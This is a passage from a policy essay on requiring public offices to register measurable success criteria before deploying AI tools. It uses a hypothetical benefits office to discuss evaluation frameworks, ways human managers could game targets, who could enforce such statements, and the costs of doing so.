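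The middle result would probably cause the most argument. The observed rise of 0.6 points is below the limit, so without the rule about the interval the managers could claim a pass. But the data are compatible with a rise of 1.2 points. In an office that decides 100,000 claims a year, even 0.6 points would mean 600 more wrong decisions. Under the statement, the office would have to repeat the test before giving the assistant to anyone else.

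In the last case the assistant saved claimants three days, which may well be worth the licence fee. The managers can argue for renewal on that ground, but they can't say the assistant met its goal.

### What current proposals add

No current proposal covers all these fields for a deployment, but several have useful parts. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, provides a step-by-step procedure for evaluating AI systems, aimed especially at small and medium-sized teams that build AI tools or adapt existing models. According to its online summary, evaluators define success criteria, choose methods and deposit a plan in a time-stamped repository before the main data collection. At the end, they publish a report that explains every departure from the plan.

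The benefits office could use this procedure almost unchanged. Its main weakness is that evaluators look for unexpected patterns after collecting the data and adjust the analysis plan. The final report would disclose the change, but readers should treat the result as exploratory. The procedure also focuses on the AI system rather than its users, so an evaluator could follow it faithfully and test only the quality of the summaries.

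*Evaluation Cards* provides a place to display such a plan, combining information about AI benchmarks and results in a single record with a field for a preregistration link. That field was filled in for 0.0% of 635 benchmarks. Some plans may exist without a link, since the system gathers most of its information automatically from sources that may omit them. The typical benchmark had only about 11% of the documentation the researchers looked for. The cards are designed to show readers what is missing without enforcing any standard, so the field may well stay empty.

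Governments have also begun to write guidance on the subject. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, announced a draft on automated benchmark tests, intended partly for deployers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. The network tells evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring before they test, because the definition limits what they can later claim. If they refine a test, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

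This is close to an amendment rule, but the guidance leaves out the studies the benefits office needs, which test whether AI helps people do their work. A newer NIST draft may be more relevant, since it sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments (ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026)).

Other proposals deal with proving when someone wrote a plan. One tool is a hash, a short string of characters computed from a document, which changes completely if anyone alters even a comma. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) published the hash of a plan frozen at 09:16 on 26 October 2026. Readers can use it to check that a copy of the plan is genuine. But the time is recorded only in the researchers' private repository, so nobody else can confirm that the plan came before the results. The paper discloses this, as *BMMS* did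 about its own predictions.

An independent time stamp closes that gap. A funding appeal on Manifund, a site where donors back projects, describes a free tool called PRML that hashes nine fields of an evaluation plan and has an outside authority sign the hash with the time. Its founder says the tool proves only that the criterion came before the result, not that the result is correct.

The founder also read 29 case studies from a Singapore government programme that asks participants, in writing, to publish their pass thresholds. A reader could work out the decision rule in three of them. The founder has an interest in finding a gap, but published the document-by-document count so that others can check it. The appeal contains a good example of an amendment. When the project's own test of success changed, the founder posted a dated correction with the old deadline and the reason for the change.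 As of late August 2026 the project had no paying customers, and one assurance firm had objected that its own assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing.

### How to comply and still cheat

A time stamp doesn't prevent an office from registering a target that is too easy. The benefits office could register a target of 23.5 days, which it would probably reach by luck. The statement makes this fairly obvious because it shows the current figure of 24 days next to the target. An outside reviewer could also ask the office to show that saving half a day is worth the price of the licence. However, an office that misses a demanding target may look worse than one that meets an easy target, so readers need to compare how much each office improved as well as whether it met its target.

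An office might instead register five purposes, each with its own measure, and announce whichever succeeds. With five independent measures, a useless assistant has about a 23% chance of at least one success. Requiring all five to succeed is too strict, since a tool that improves every measure would pass all five only 33% of the time if each test had 80% power. Naming one primary measure solves the statistical problem, but by Weiss's argument the project may lose some of its backers.

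Vague wording is harder to spot than a low threshold. *Estimands in published protocols of randomised trials* grades each part of a trial's estimand as stated, inferable or not inferable, and a registry could grade purpose statements the same way. A more practical check is to give two analysts the same invented results before launch and ask each for a verdict. If they disagree, the office rewrites the statement. This takes a few days of skilled work, and many small offices would have to hire outside help to do it.

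If registration is secret, an office could time-stamp ten different statements, publish only their hashes, and a year later reveal the one that came true, with a valid time stamp. A public register would prevent this by giving each deployment one number and accepting one statement for it. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* applies a similar principle to AI research agents by counting every audit that starts towards the total, even if nobody finishes it. The drawback is that embarrassing failures and abandoned projects also become public.

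Finally, staff can improve the measure without improving the service. Managers could lower the median by taking simple claims first and leaving the difficult ones in the pile. Caseworkers could delay marking a claim as complete, which is when the clock starts. The office can make both harder to hide by also publishing the time from first submission and the wait that nine in ten claimants stay under. These extra figures aren't the test of whether the assistant succeeded, but they would show whether the median had fallen while the longest waits grew. However, each added figure takes work to collect and gives managers another number to quote if the main one disappoints.

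### Who could insist on a statement?

A buyer has the most leverage just before it signs a contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) examined state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. It found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate and only 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability, although some contracts run for a decade or more. It recommends that states demand a fact sheet from the vendor before awarding or renewing a contract. States often adopt contracts that another state has negotiated, so a clause, good or bad, could spread widely.

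However, a contract mainly binds the vendor, and here the benefits office is the buyer. The office could make renewal depend on meeting its registered criterion, which would give it a reason to check the result. But the vendor would then push for an easy criterion, and an office that wanted the assistant might agree.

The office's funder has less reason to be lenient with it. Carro and colleagues note that many funding bodies in science already require or encourage researchers to preregister. A finance ministry could do the same by withholding part of a project's budget until the office reports its results against its statement. The ministry should release the money for an honest report, whatever the result. Paying only for success would encourage false figures like those veterans' hospitals produced when managers' ratings depended on waiting times.

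Legislatures can use a sunset clause, under which a programme ends on a set date unless they vote to renew it. Texas has applied this to many state agencies since 1977, with a formal review before each vote. The programme could really end, but lawmakers can always renew it, as the French parliament tried to do with its camera experiment. A sunset clause is more useful if the law also contains a threshold, but few deployments are important enough to have their own law.

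Auditors are better placed to check the result than to demand the statement. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* recommends that outsiders examine a system throughout its life, rather than mostly after launch, as in a traditional audit. The researchers tried their method on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance and a company's tool for tagging documents. An assessor who arrives early can point out that nobody is recording the baseline while there is still time to record it.

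Auditors who arrive after a system is deployed have to reconstruct its goal. In *Impact Matters!*, Züger, State and Winter (2026) present an audit for AI projects that claim to do good, which they developed partly because such projects rarely make their goals transparent. Auditors interview the people involved about how the project is supposed to achieve its effects. The method is valuable for systems already in use, but it relies on people's memories of the goal.

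Regulators have legal force and could make a difference with small changes to existing rules. The US budget office could remove the option of a purely qualitative analysis, so that high-impact systems must have a metric and a threshold. Canada could require a department's report on effectiveness to use the measure it named before launch. Neither change would need a new form. However, most AI uses fall outside the rules for high-risk systems, and audits of existing inventories suggest that agencies would often fill in the new fields late or not at all.

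Journals did much to make registration normal in medicine. They have little influence over a benefits office, but they could influence researchers who study deployments. Wilder and Zhou want machine-learning venues to require researchers to declare whether they preregistered a field experiment. Gundersen (2021), in *The Case Against Registered Reports*, found that none of the top twenty AI journals offered registered reports.

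The funder is the strongest candidate to enforce a statement, because it can require one before releasing money and can act without waiting for a scandal. It usually lacks the staff to check waiting times, so it would need an auditor to measure the result. A public register would let claimants see whether the funder had required a statement and whether the auditor had measured the result.

### The case against

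The most obvious objection is the staff time required. If a statement took five working days to prepare, writing one for each of the 3,611 AI uses in the US federal inventory would take about 80 years of staff time. Covering only the 445 high-impact uses would take about ten. Evaluations like the one above, with four full-time reviewers, would take far more. That would be far too much work for a tool that twenty people use to tidy up their emails. Their team could instead write four lines giving the problem, the measure, the current figure and the date it will look again.

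Some information is also sensitive. A bank may not want competitors to know how much money it expects an AI system to save, and a tax office can't publish exactly how it measures success against fraud if that would help people avoid detection. These deployers could publish a hash of the statement at launch and the text on the date of judgement, or deposit the text with a regulator. Either option protects the record from later changes, but the people affected couldn't object to the goal before launch. The benefits office has a weaker excuse for secrecy, because publishing its target for waiting times would not reveal how the vendor's model works.

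A harder objection is that registration may discourage people from trying things. Gundersen, who generally favours registered reports, accepts that they don't help researchers who are still looking for a hypothesis, and that the extra review slows fast-moving work. For a similar reason, Wilder and Zhou would let researchers run pilots without fixing outcomes in advance, but expect them to limit their main claims to what a pilot can show, such as whether a system is feasible to run and what went wrong. These terms are fair, provided the pilot has an end date and the office registers a criterion before full deployment.

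Even with the exemption, offices would still fear public failure. An office that registers a target of 19 days and reaches 21 may face headlines about a failed AI project, while one that promised only "better service" and saved no time can announce a success. As long as registration is voluntary, only offices that make precise promises take this risk. A funder could reduce it by requiring statements from every office that buys a similar tool, so that their results appear side by side.
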